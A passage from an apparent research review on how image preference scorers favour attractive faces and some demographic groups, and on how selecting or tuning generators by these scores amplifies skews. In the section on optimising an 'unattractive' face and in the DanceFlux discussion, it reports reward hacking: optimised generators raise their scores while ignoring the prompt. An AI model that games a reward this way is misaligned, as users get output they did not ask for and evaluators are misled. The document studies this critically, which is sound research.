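The generators alone may explain the shares. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the labeller classified 59.1% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion as White, and much of HPDv2 comes from earlier versions of the same generator. The prompts and labelling methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 43% would not be surprising even if raters ignored ethnicity. Some prompts also name an ethnic group, and if both images follow such a prompt, the choice between them isn't evidence of an ethnic preference.

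Cai and colleagues' tests of the scorers are evidence against a strong preference for White people in HPDv2. Training on choices that favoured White people should have raised White people's scores relative to other groups, but their share of the softmax-converted scores fell from 16.1% with CLIP to 10.1% with HPSv2.0. With PickScore it was 15.0%, which is not a statistically significant change from CLIP. Neither the other audit, in which HPS ranked White people highest, nor the 43% and 40% figures settle the question for HPSv2.

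The shares do suggest that some groups rarely appeared. Southeast Asian people made up 1.4% of the HPDv2 figures and 0.2% of the Pick-a-Pic figures. That 0.2% would be about 30 of the Pick-a-Pic pairs that Cai and colleagues analysed, which gives a scorer little to learn from.

### Do people rank attractive faces higher?

Raters may also respond to how good-looking a person is. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Harvey Mannering and colleagues at the University of Southampton tested this with 47 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

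Each participant ranked 20 groups of four faces. The instructions described all the images as AI-generated, but two in each group were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a generator trained on it. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

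The main analysis used only the two photographs in each group, to avoid differences in quality between real and generated images. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher whether the instructions mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Familiar faces did not tend to rank higher, but more trustworthy-looking faces did, though the evidence was weaker than for attractiveness.

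The effect was larger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028). This p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056. The evidence that wording matters is therefore much weaker than the evidence that attractiveness matters. If the effect of wording is real, asking about fidelity reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

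One reason may be that attractive faces look more real to people. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who showed participants only real faces and asked which were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more likely participants were to call it real.

One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have rated a face more highly to be consistent with having ranked it first. Using separate groups for the two tasks would avoid this. The photographs may also differ in quality. None carried CelebA-HQ's "blurry" label, but they could still differ in lighting or focus, and a flattering studio portrait can both make its subject look more attractive and be a better photograph.

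The results may not apply to ordinary faces, because celebrities are often better-looking than average and professionals take many of their pictures. The paper doesn't report the raters' demographics, so it can't show whether the effect differs between groups.

### Simulated leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LMArena compute Elo ratings from users' votes on which of two images is better. To see how attractiveness could affect such a ranking, Mannering and colleagues treated photographs and generated faces as two competing teams. They selected less attractive photographs (average rating 34.1) and more attractive generated faces (average rating 67.9). Both teams started at 1500 points, and participants' rankings decided each match. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with the matches in random order.

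They also ran the reverse comparison, in which the photographs scored higher for attractiveness, averaging 63.5 against 53.7 for the generated faces. The table shows which set had the higher Elo score.

| Instruction | Generated faces more attractive | Photographs more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated faces by 117 | Generated faces by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | Generated faces by 131 | Photographs by 24 |
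| Both combined | Generated faces by 124 | Photographs by 12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of matches, and a lead of 12 means about 52%. The two comparisons aren't symmetrical, because the gap in attractiveness was 33.8 points in the first and 9.8 in the second. When Mannering and colleagues repeated the simulation for other gaps, the photographs' rating generally rose as the photographs became more attractive relative to the generated faces.

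The paper's conclusion that attractiveness can outweigh quality depends on the assumption that the photographs are better images. The second comparison casts doubt on that assumption, because the photographs were more attractive yet only tied with the generated faces on fidelity. Participants may have seen little difference in quality, or even preferred the generated images. If so, attractiveness decided many close choices, which is a weaker finding than attractiveness overriding a clear difference in quality.

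The standard error of each rating is only 0.6 points, but it measures how much the results changed when the simulation reshuffled the matches, not the uncertainty from having only 47 participants. Real leaderboards also cover many subjects besides faces, such as landscapes, text and products. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulations as constructed scenarios that reveal a possible weakness, not as a measurement of bias in existing rankings.

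### Editing one facial attribute at a time

To test whether scorers show the same tendency, Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an editing model to change one attribute at a time. CelebA-HQ labels 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young", "chubby" and "wearing lipstick". For each portrait and attribute, the team made four edits of random strength, some increasing the attribute and some reducing it. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a face".

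They then calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score. A correlation of 1 would mean the score rises in a straight line with the edit, and 0 would mean there is no linear relationship. The test included MPS, a CLIP-based preference scorer from 2024, along with CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor for comparison.

| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlations with other attributes |
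|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |

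"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for every preference scorer except ImageReward. The comparison with CLIP suggests that this came from training on human choices. CLIP's score fell as the edits added lipstick (−0.31), while PickScore's rose (0.51). The comparison may be inexact because the paper cites OpenAI's original CLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2 start from a larger version trained by the OpenCLIP project.

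HPSv3 still shows the pattern even though it uses Qwen2-VL instead of CLIP, so a shared backbone is an unlikely explanation. However, it shares some training data with the other scorers. Ma and colleagues also added real photographs to its training data, keeping only the top 10% in each category by aesthetic score. If attractive people were common in those photographs, the scorer could have learned to associate them with high quality.

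ImageReward's scores correlated most strongly with narrow eyes (−0.39). Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward ranked Asian people lowest, and the two results could be related. But the edits might also have made people appear to squint, so testing for a link would require labels for both eye shape and perceived race.

### What the "attractive" label measures

CelebA-HQ's "attractive" label records the opinions of the people who labelled the dataset. If they applied it more often to young women, the editing model may have learned to make a face younger and more feminine when asked to make it attractive. A scorer that favoured young women would then show a high correlation with "attractive" even if it didn't respond to attractiveness itself. This may have happened with PickScore, since its five strongest correlations include youth, arched eyebrows and lipstick.

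Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may change related attributes and image quality as well as the intended feature. One check would be to calculate the correlation separately for men and women and for different age groups, with several groups of people rating attractiveness. The same check matters for attempts to remove attractiveness from the scores, because a correction based on biased labels would carry over their bias.

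Unedited photographs avoid flaws introduced by the editing model. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the "attractive" label on CelebA-HQ photographs and the beauty ratings, from 1 to 5, of face photographs in SCUT-FBP5500. Attractiveness can therefore account for about 12% of the variation in HPSv3's scores (0.35 squared), though better lighting in photographs of attractive people could explain some of that. Mannering and colleagues focused on HPSv3 here because they considered it the only preference scorer in the test trained on real photographs. But HPSv2 would also have been a reasonable choice, because its training set, HPDv2, contains 28,272 photographs.

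They also used LASSO regression, which predicts a score from many attributes and drops the least useful ones as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. The last attribute to remain is always the one most strongly correlated with the score on its own, so the order adds little information beyond that correlation. The large gap between the two penalties is more informative because it suggests that the other labels added much less once the model included attractiveness.

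The team repeated the editing test with an empty prompt, a sentence naming the edited attribute, and a description of each image by the language model Gemma 4. Detailed descriptions generally reduced the correlation with attractiveness, probably because they gave the scorer more detail to match, but they eliminated it only for ImageReward, one of the five scorers. An audit that uses only "a photo of a face" may therefore overstate the effect for users who write detailed prompts.

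### Do instructions explain ImageReward's lower figure?

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward shows less bias because its annotators judged prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, while the instructions for other datasets put more weight on personal taste. ImageReward's annotators also rated each image on several scales before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. In the user study, participants who took longer showed less attractiveness bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

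In ImageReward's instructions, however, Xu and colleagues defined fidelity to include being "aesthetically pleasing", and the highest fidelity rating called for "beautiful and coordinated pictures". An annotator who followed these instructions could still have favoured an attractive face.

The scorer also differs from the others in its backbone, its raters and its images. Its strongest correlation with any facial attribute was 0.39, so it may respond less to facial changes of any kind. A lack of prompts about people is an unlikely explanation, since 3,360 of its 8,878 prompts were about people.

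Two experiments could help separate the possible causes. The first would run the face-editing test on the versions of HPSv3 that Ma and colleagues trained separately on the ImageReward, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic data, to show how much of the difference comes from the datasets and how much from the backbone. The second would isolate the effect of the instructions by randomly assigning raters to different wordings, having them judge the same images, and training a scorer on each set of choices. The user study did the rating step of this second experiment on a small scale but trained no scorers.

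### Who the raters were

The developers published different amounts of information about their raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Reported background | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired through an annotation company | 95.8% had at least a college-level education | Gender, age, race, nationality |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | 32 women and 25 men; 50 in the age groups up to 35; 50 with college or university education | Race, nationality |
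| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 web application users | Recruited through social media | Gender, age, education, race, nationality |
| HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3 | Hired annotators, plus Midjourney users | Annotators: 56% women, 89% aged 18 to 40, from varied occupations | Race and nationality of annotators; all demographics of Midjourney users |

Many of the raters for ImageReward and HPDv2 were probably Chinese, though neither paper states this. ImageReward's guidelines included Chinese machine translations of the prompts and discussed attitudes to nudity in "the Chinese cultural environment". Wu and colleagues paid HPDv2's annotators 20 Chinese yuan an hour and warned them about errors in machine translation. If many raters were Chinese, a simple preference for their own group would not explain why ImageReward and HPS ranked Asian people lowest in Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit.

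The raters' ages may also matter. Most of HPDv2's annotators were under 35, and the largest age group in HPDv3 was 21 to 30. Ma and colleagues count their annotators' familiarity with fashion trends as an advantage and say the data captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Those preferences may suit an advertising tool, but they are a narrow basis for a general measure of image quality. Older raters might respond differently to signs of age in a face, but none of these papers tests this.

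To test whether a score gap began with a particular group of raters, future datasets would need to link each choice to an anonymous rater and, with consent, to that person's background. Better demographic totals alone would not show whether groups of raters disagreed. Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made each choice in HPDv2, so nobody can compare the choices of its 32 women with those of its 25 men. Researchers can use Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user IDs to find users with different tastes, but not to learn their age, gender or ethnicity.

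## What happens when images are selected or tuned by score

A score gap has little effect until a developer uses the scores to choose images or alter the generator. It then starts to change who appears in images. Such use is common. Mannering and colleagues read the documentation for the 18 models on a leading ranking of open-weight image generators in August 2026, and found that developers had tuned at least ten on preferences. Three had no such tuning, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

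### Choosing the best of several images

In best-of-N selection, a developer generates N images from one prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator doesn't change.

Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often, and a scorer gives images of men slightly higher scores. If the images don't differ in any other way that affects the score, an image of a man always scores higher than an image of a woman, however small the gap. If the system generates four images and shows the user the one with the highest score, the user sees a woman only when all four show women. The chance of that is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, so about 94% of the images users see show men.

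Real images also differ in sharpness, composition and match to the prompt, and these differences often outweigh the score gap between genders. The table gives the share of selected images that would show a man. The last two columns assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both genders, and give the gap in standard deviations.

| Images per prompt | No other differences | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.6 |
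|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 58% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 61% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 68% | 82% |

Cai and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.6 for HPSv2.0. The effect grows with N because the selected image comes from the top of the score range, where images of men outnumber images of women by a wider margin than near the average.

### Tuning the generator's weights

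Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so that high-scoring images become more likely for every later user. Some methods calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjust the weights to raise it. Others have the scorer choose between pairs of images and train the generator on those choices. Many methods also penalise the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour:

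objective = average score − β × divergence from the original generator

A larger β means a stronger penalty. With the usual measure of divergence, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the objective is highest when

new probability of an image ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose images of men score 0.3 higher on average, and the scores again follow bell curves with equal spread. Tuning then multiplies the odds of drawing a man by e^(0.3/β). If β is 0.1, this is e³, or about 20, which turns an equal split into about 95% men. Training usually stops before it gets this far, but a small score gap can have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

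### Optimising the starting noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, introduced a method that leaves the weights alone and changes the random noise from which an image starts. It uses generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step, which makes it practical to calculate how each value in the noise affects the score. The method generates an image, scores it, adjusts the noise and repeats:

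new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ1 × score1 + λ2 × score2 + …]

The gradient is the direction in which the bracketed total rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. Each λ is the weight given to one scorer. K keeps the noise similar to the random noise that the generator was built to use:

K(noise) = (d − 1) × log(length) − length²/2

Here d is the number of values in the noise, and the length is the square root of the sum of their squares. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), which is typical of random noise. But K depends only on the length, and noises of the same length can produce pictures of different people. The rule has no term for keeping the same person, so many small steps towards a higher score can change who is in the picture.

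Eyring and colleagues recommend combining several scorers and stopping within 50 steps. Otherwise the method may lead to reward hacking, where an image gets a high score without being what people want.

### Why a scorer can't check its own selections

When a developer selects images by score, the average score of the selected images rises whether or not they are better. Even if the scores were random numbers, keeping the highest-scoring image of every ten would raise the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Tuning has the same problem, so to check whether the images improved, the developer needs a measure they did not use for selection or tuning.

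A second scorer may not be independent enough to reveal problems caused by tuning with the first. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested DanceFlux, a version of the generator FLUX that its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. They added requests for effects usually considered unattractive, such as poor lighting, to ordinary captions. They then scored the resulting images against the original captions with HPSv3, which wasn't used in the tuning. DanceFlux followed the requests less often than the untuned FLUX but scored higher, averaging 12.78 compared with 9.07. HPSv3 rewarded the same conventional look as HPSv2.1, so it didn't reveal the problem. Human judgments of whether the images matched the requests would be a better check.

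### Sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test how optimising for a scorer changes pictures of people. They did this with three generators, one scorer at a time. The first experiment used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Every prompt specified gender, and most also specified race and an activity.

A classifier rated the sexual content of each image before and after optimisation on a four-level scale from "neutral" to "high", and every level above neutral counted as sexual. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of sexual images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin area was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The largest rise in sexual content, 25 points, came from using PickScore with the generator PixArt-α.

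The 19 points include images at the "low" level, so not all the images counted are explicit. The classifier may also label a woman's picture as sexual more readily than a man's in similar clothes. The skin measurement doesn't depend on that classifier and shows the same pattern, which makes the gender difference more convincing. PickScore's results on MJ-Bench's nudity pairs are also consistent with these findings.

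The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 steps with a single scorer, while Eyring and colleagues recommend fewer steps and several scorers.

### Changes in perceived race

The second experiment used prompts for 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", that didn't mention race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to start with images of people from different groups, but the generators rarely produced some of these groups when the prompt didn't specify them, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would.

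To find noise that would produce an image of a Black female doctor, for example, the researchers generated three reference images with a prompt that specified her race and gender. They then adjusted the noise for 200 steps under a prompt that specified only gender and occupation, and for another 200 under the neutral prompt. At each step, they used a CLIP model to measure how closely the image resembled the references and matched descriptions of the intended person. The search sometimes failed, so they labelled the perceived race of the person in each image before and after running ReNO.

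HPS turned 89% of the images first labelled non-White into images of White people, ImageReward 76% and CLIP 36%. Images of White people nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of images of women into images of men, and CLIP more than 26%.

These numbers may overstate the scorers' preference for White people. If a generator usually draws a White doctor, the search has to find unusual noise that produces a Black doctor. A small change to that noise might restore the usual picture, regardless of how the scorer rates it. The same effect could explain the changes from women to men in occupations where the generator usually draws men.

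When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward, more people from other groups became Black. This is some evidence against the explanation that any change to the noise restores the default, since lowering the scores should then have made people White too.

A difference in image quality could also explain the reversal. A generator may produce fewer defects when it draws the kinds of people it usually shows. Raising the score would then produce more images of those people, and lowering it would produce fewer, even if the scorer responded only to quality.

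Abdel Magid and colleagues also included a control that replaced the scorer with a formula for fine detail, which is related to how well an image file compresses. The formula contains no information about people. If it changed the noise as much as HPS did without changing the race of the people shown, that would show that changing the noise isn't enough to cause the drift. But in the main paper the control rewards fine detail, while the formula in the supplement rewards its absence. The paper's discussion of race also doesn't include the control's results. Without those results and a measure of how far each method moved the noise, the control provides little evidence about what causes the drift.

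Another weakness is that the race labels came from a labeller that relied on CLIP, which also guided the search for the starting noise and is the basis of HPS. A starting image could therefore be labelled as showing a Black or Asian person even if this was unclear to a human viewer, then lose that label after a minor change. Having people label the images before and after optimisation would test this.

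Mannering and colleagues tuned a face generator with PickScore, without using the search or the CLIP labeller, and compared 1,000 images made from the same random noise before and after tuning. According to a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, non-White faces commonly became White. This supports the finding that optimisation can reduce racial variety, but it doesn't isolate a preference for White people. The generator had learned from celebrity portraits, and tuning may have made it draw its most common type of face more often.

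### Optimising an "unattractive" face

Optimisation can also override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and generated 5,000 images with each of three generators. They scored attractiveness from 0 to 1 using a model trained on people's ratings of faces.

After 20 steps, the average had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, even though its pictures now showed the opposite of what the prompt requested. This is a clear case of reward hacking. It happened well within the 50 steps that Eyring and colleagues recommend, though with only one scorer.

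Some of the rise in predicted attractiveness may reflect other changes in the pictures. If PixArt-α drew an unattractive face as a distorted one, for example, removing the distortion would also raise it. In a smaller test with 300 images from PixArt-α, optimisation also changed 61 faces from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group looked younger. The classifier labelled every face as White both before and after optimisation, so the test couldn't detect any racial drift.

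The gender changes went in the opposite direction from those Abdel Magid and colleagues found with ImageReward and CLIP. The two studies used different scorers, and the prompts were for faces in one and people at work in the other. The direction of the change may depend on both the scorer and the prompts.

### Tuned video models

Tuning can reduce a skew as well as increase it. Cai and colleagues tuned the same video generator separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore by scoring individual frames. They then measured who appeared in the videos.

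The gender scores below come from prompts that specified ethnicity but not gender, and a score of 0 means an equal split. The White shares come from prompts that specified neither ethnicity nor gender, and are estimates based on the number of groups that appeared.

| Generator | Gender score | Share of men | Estimated White share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 90% | 89% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% | 87% |
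| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.37 | 69% | 88% |

The increase with HPSv2.0 fits its strong preference for men in matched images. The large decreases with the other two are harder to explain, because their preference for women was small and barely different from CLIP's. Tuning may have amplified that small preference. Or the scorers may have rewarded features that generators give to women more often than to men, such as the youthful faces that scored well in Mannering and colleagues' editing tests.

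A scorer's gap also doesn't reliably predict what tuning will do. T2V-Turbo-V1's developers tuned it with HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text. Its gender score was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the original generator. The other two models or the training process may have outweighed HPSv2.1's effect. A developer therefore has to measure skew in the tuned generator as well as test the scorer. The same applies when developers try to correct a skew with a scorer deliberately trained to favour women, as Cai and colleagues did.

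After tuning with either version of HPS, the number of ethnic groups in the videos fell from four to two, leaving only White and Middle Eastern people. Cai and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 as improving the balance between White and Black people, but no Black people appeared after tuning with it, and the estimated White share also suggests no improvement. The small changes in that share could be noise, because there were only 420 videos per generator and so few people from other groups.

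### How people ranked tuned generators

Chen and colleagues had people rank MJ-Bench's six tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on safety, bias, and how well their images matched the prompt. Lower numbers are better.

| Scorer or judge used for tuning | Match to prompt | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
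| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

The generator tuned with HPSv2.1 came first on match to the prompt, second on bias and last on safety. Good results on one measure are therefore weak evidence of good results on the others, although its lead on match is small. Ranks from one to six would average 3.5 if there were no ties. The average ranks here are well below that, so raters must often have considered several images equally good.

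The bias ranking doesn't show whether tuning with HPSv2.1 made the generator more or less biased, because it didn't include the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each generator also produced only one image per prompt in each comparison, so raters could notice a stereotyped picture but not a demographic skew.

### Narrower artistic expression

Guo and colleagues argue that tuning on a general standard of beauty restricts what users can create. Artists may want harsh lighting, clashing colours or a frightening face, and a scorer trained on average taste can penalise these. They also worry that users will gradually adapt their taste to the pictures they get.

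The scorers were tested on 300 captions to which a language model had added requests for effects that raters usually mark down. One image was generated from each original caption and one from its altered version. Each scorer's choice of which image better matched the altered caption was then compared with that of a larger vision-language model, which had been checked against human ratings. HPSv3 matched the reference model's choice only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, 85% for PickScore and 91% for CLIP. Since CLIP is a fairly small model, its high score shows that difficulty understanding the prompts doesn't explain HPSv3's result.

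HPSv3 also favoured conventional images over real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur and film grain. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 such photographs and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompts requested the effects. The researchers also found that about 10,000 paintings scored lower on average than images from most modern generators, but this comparison is weaker because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts.

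The effect also appeared in generated faces. Guo and colleagues requested faces showing four emotions and used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed the requested emotion, with higher scores being better.

| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Flux Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

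DanceFlux did better than FLUX.1-dev on happy faces and worse on angry, fearful and sad ones. Flux Krea's developers also used preference tuning, but they tuned to their own taste and started from a less processed version of FLUX. Flux Krea did better than DanceFlux on all three negative emotions, so preference tuning doesn't always suppress them. Each score averages only 30 prompts, so small differences may be noise.

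Guo and colleagues accept attractive pictures as a default, which a developer might justify because most users want them, but they argue that an explicit request should override it. They point to Google's Nano Banana, which followed unconventional requests well and could still produce conventional pictures. The harm also varies between scorers. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, for example, didn't significantly reduce how often the model followed the altered prompts.

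## Checking agreement with raters from different groups

A scorer can agree with most raters and still agree poorly with some groups of them. Suppose one group supplies 80% of the ratings in a test set. The scorer picks the same image as raters from that group 85% of the time, but matches everyone else only 55% of the time:

overall agreement = (0.8 × 85%) + (0.2 × 55%) = 79%

The scorer agrees with the smaller group 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, but its overall agreement is 79%, the same as if it matched both groups 79% of the time. Developers pool raters in this way in the accuracy figures they publish for preference scorers. Pooling also gives them little reason to fix the problem, because a 5-point gain with the larger group raises the overall figure by 4 points, while the same gain with the smaller group raises it by 1.

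Reporting agreement separately for each group shows the gap but doesn't explain it. The scorer may have learned preferences that the smaller group doesn't share, or members of that group may disagree so much among themselves that no single score could match most of their choices. To find out which, a researcher has to measure how well the group's members agree with each other.

### Agreement within and between groups

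Raw agreement is a poor guide, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Inter-rater reliability allows for this:

reliability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 30% of images harmful. If they answered at random, both would say "harmful" for 9% of images and "harmless" for 49%, so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 68%, their reliability is (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.24. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance.

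The group association index compares a group's internal reliability with its reliability when paired with everyone else:

group association index = reliability within the group / reliability between the group and others

An index of 1 means that group members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher value means that the group shares a distinct view. The index doesn't show whether that view is stricter or more lenient. Because it is a ratio, it can also be high even when agreement within the group is weak.

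### How harm ratings differ between groups

The largest study of this kind on generated images comes from Google DeepMind. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, introduced DIVE, a set of 1,000 prompts, each with one generated image. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. Each rater judged about 50 images, and each image received about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to rate how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

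Reliability across all the raters was only 0.24, partly because of how the images were chosen. They came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people submitted harmless-looking prompts that had produced unsafe images. Five raters trained on a safety policy had already checked each submission, and Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images that had split opinion. The submitter and all five policy raters called the image unsafe in 44% of cases in the original collection, but in only 5.5% in DIVE. People would probably agree more on a typical set of images, which would include many obvious cases.

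Women and Black raters gave higher harm ratings on average. On a scale from 0 to 4, personal harm ratings averaged 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men, and 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters. In the Mann-Whitney test, the probability that a woman's rating exceeded a man's was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater's exceeded a White rater's was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference and a tie normally counts as half. For the youngest raters against the oldest, the probability was 0.503. That difference from 0.5 is statistically significant in a dataset this large but too small to matter.

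The differences between groups depended on the wording of the question. When raters estimated how harmful other people would find an image, rather than how harmful they found it themselves, the probability for women against men fell from 0.55 to 0.52, and for Black against White raters from 0.57 to 0.53. A study that asks only about harm to others will therefore find less disagreement between groups than one that asks about personal harm.

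For the group association index, Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each rater's two answers. These are some of the results:

| Rater group | Reliability within the group | Reliability with others | Group association index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Gen Z (18–27) | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Black, Millennial (28–43) | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| Black, Gen X (44 and over) | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |
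| All Black raters | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| All White raters | 0.268 | 0.252 | 1.06 |
| All women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 |
| All men | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.98 |
| East Asian, Gen X | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 |

Young Black raters formed the most distinct groups. Only the results for Gen Z Black raters, Millennial Black raters, and Black raters as a whole remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Black raters as a whole agreed with each other about as much as other groups did, but agreed less with raters outside the group. The two younger groups also agreed unusually well among themselves. An audit by age alone would have missed this, since Gen Z raters as a whole scored only 1.04.

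Even so, most of the variation lies within groups. The highest internal reliability in the table is 0.326, so knowing that a rater is Black and under 28 does little to predict how that person will rate a particular image. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports a similar result for eight datasets, two of them of generated images. It models each rater's tendency to give high or low ratings and measures how much of the variation in that tendency demographics explain. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity accounted for about 5% on average. The rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries with similar survey answers about values, also accounted for about 5%.

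A small average difference can still change the verdict on some images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety check, in which five people rate an image and their average rating decides whether it is safe. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. They counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the repetitions. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the others passed. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that around 10% of items in the datasets they studied would wrongly count as safe if annotators ignored cultural background.

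DIVE's groups are also broad. Its "East Asian" category includes Middle Eastern raters, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asian ones. All raters lived in the US or the UK, had education beyond school, and agreed to see harmful content. People who avoid such studies might give higher ratings.

### Comparison with policy-trained raters

Companies often rely on a few raters who have studied a written safety policy. An earlier paper on the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), compared these policy raters with the demographically diverse raters. For 25% of the images, most policy raters said "safe" but the diverse raters found the image harmful. The two groups disagreed most about images showing bias.

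Automatic classifiers had the same weakness. DIVE ran LlavaGuard and a similar classifier, ShieldGemma, on all 1,000 images. The table shows how many images passed all three checks.

| Type of harm | Images | Passed by the policy raters and both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) |

Bias may be harder to catch because it depends more on context. One DIVE prompt is "a group of typical scientists". The image generated from it doesn't violate any policy on sex or violence, and a rater has to recognise the stereotype to object to it.

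The 25% figure overstates how often policy raters would miss harm in ordinary use, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which the policy raters had overruled the person who submitted them. According to the published vote counts, a majority of policy raters had flagged about 53% of the original collection, but only 24% of the images in DIVE.

The two sets of raters also answered different questions. Policy raters decided whether an image was safe, while the diverse raters judged how harmful it was. The researchers again used the higher of the diverse raters' two answers, so an image could count as harmful because raters thought other people would object. Nobody recorded the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their training from that of their background.

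Policy raters are sometimes stricter than diverse raters, and they flagged some violent images that the diverse raters considered safe. In an earlier dataset of chatbot conversations, the experts' labels leaned more towards "unsafe" than the diverse raters' labels did. The direction of the disagreement seems to depend on the content and the policy, so a developer has to check it for each use.

### Using a model to represent a group

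Collecting 32 ratings per image is expensive, so DIVE tested whether a vision-language judge could stand in for each group. The judge, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma, received an image and its prompt and gave a harm score from 0 to 4. In a second version of the test, it was told to take the perspective of a particular group, such as Gen X Asian women. A third version added a few example ratings.

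The table shows how well the model's scores matched each group's ratings, measured with Kendall's tau. A tau of 1 means the scores and ratings rank the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

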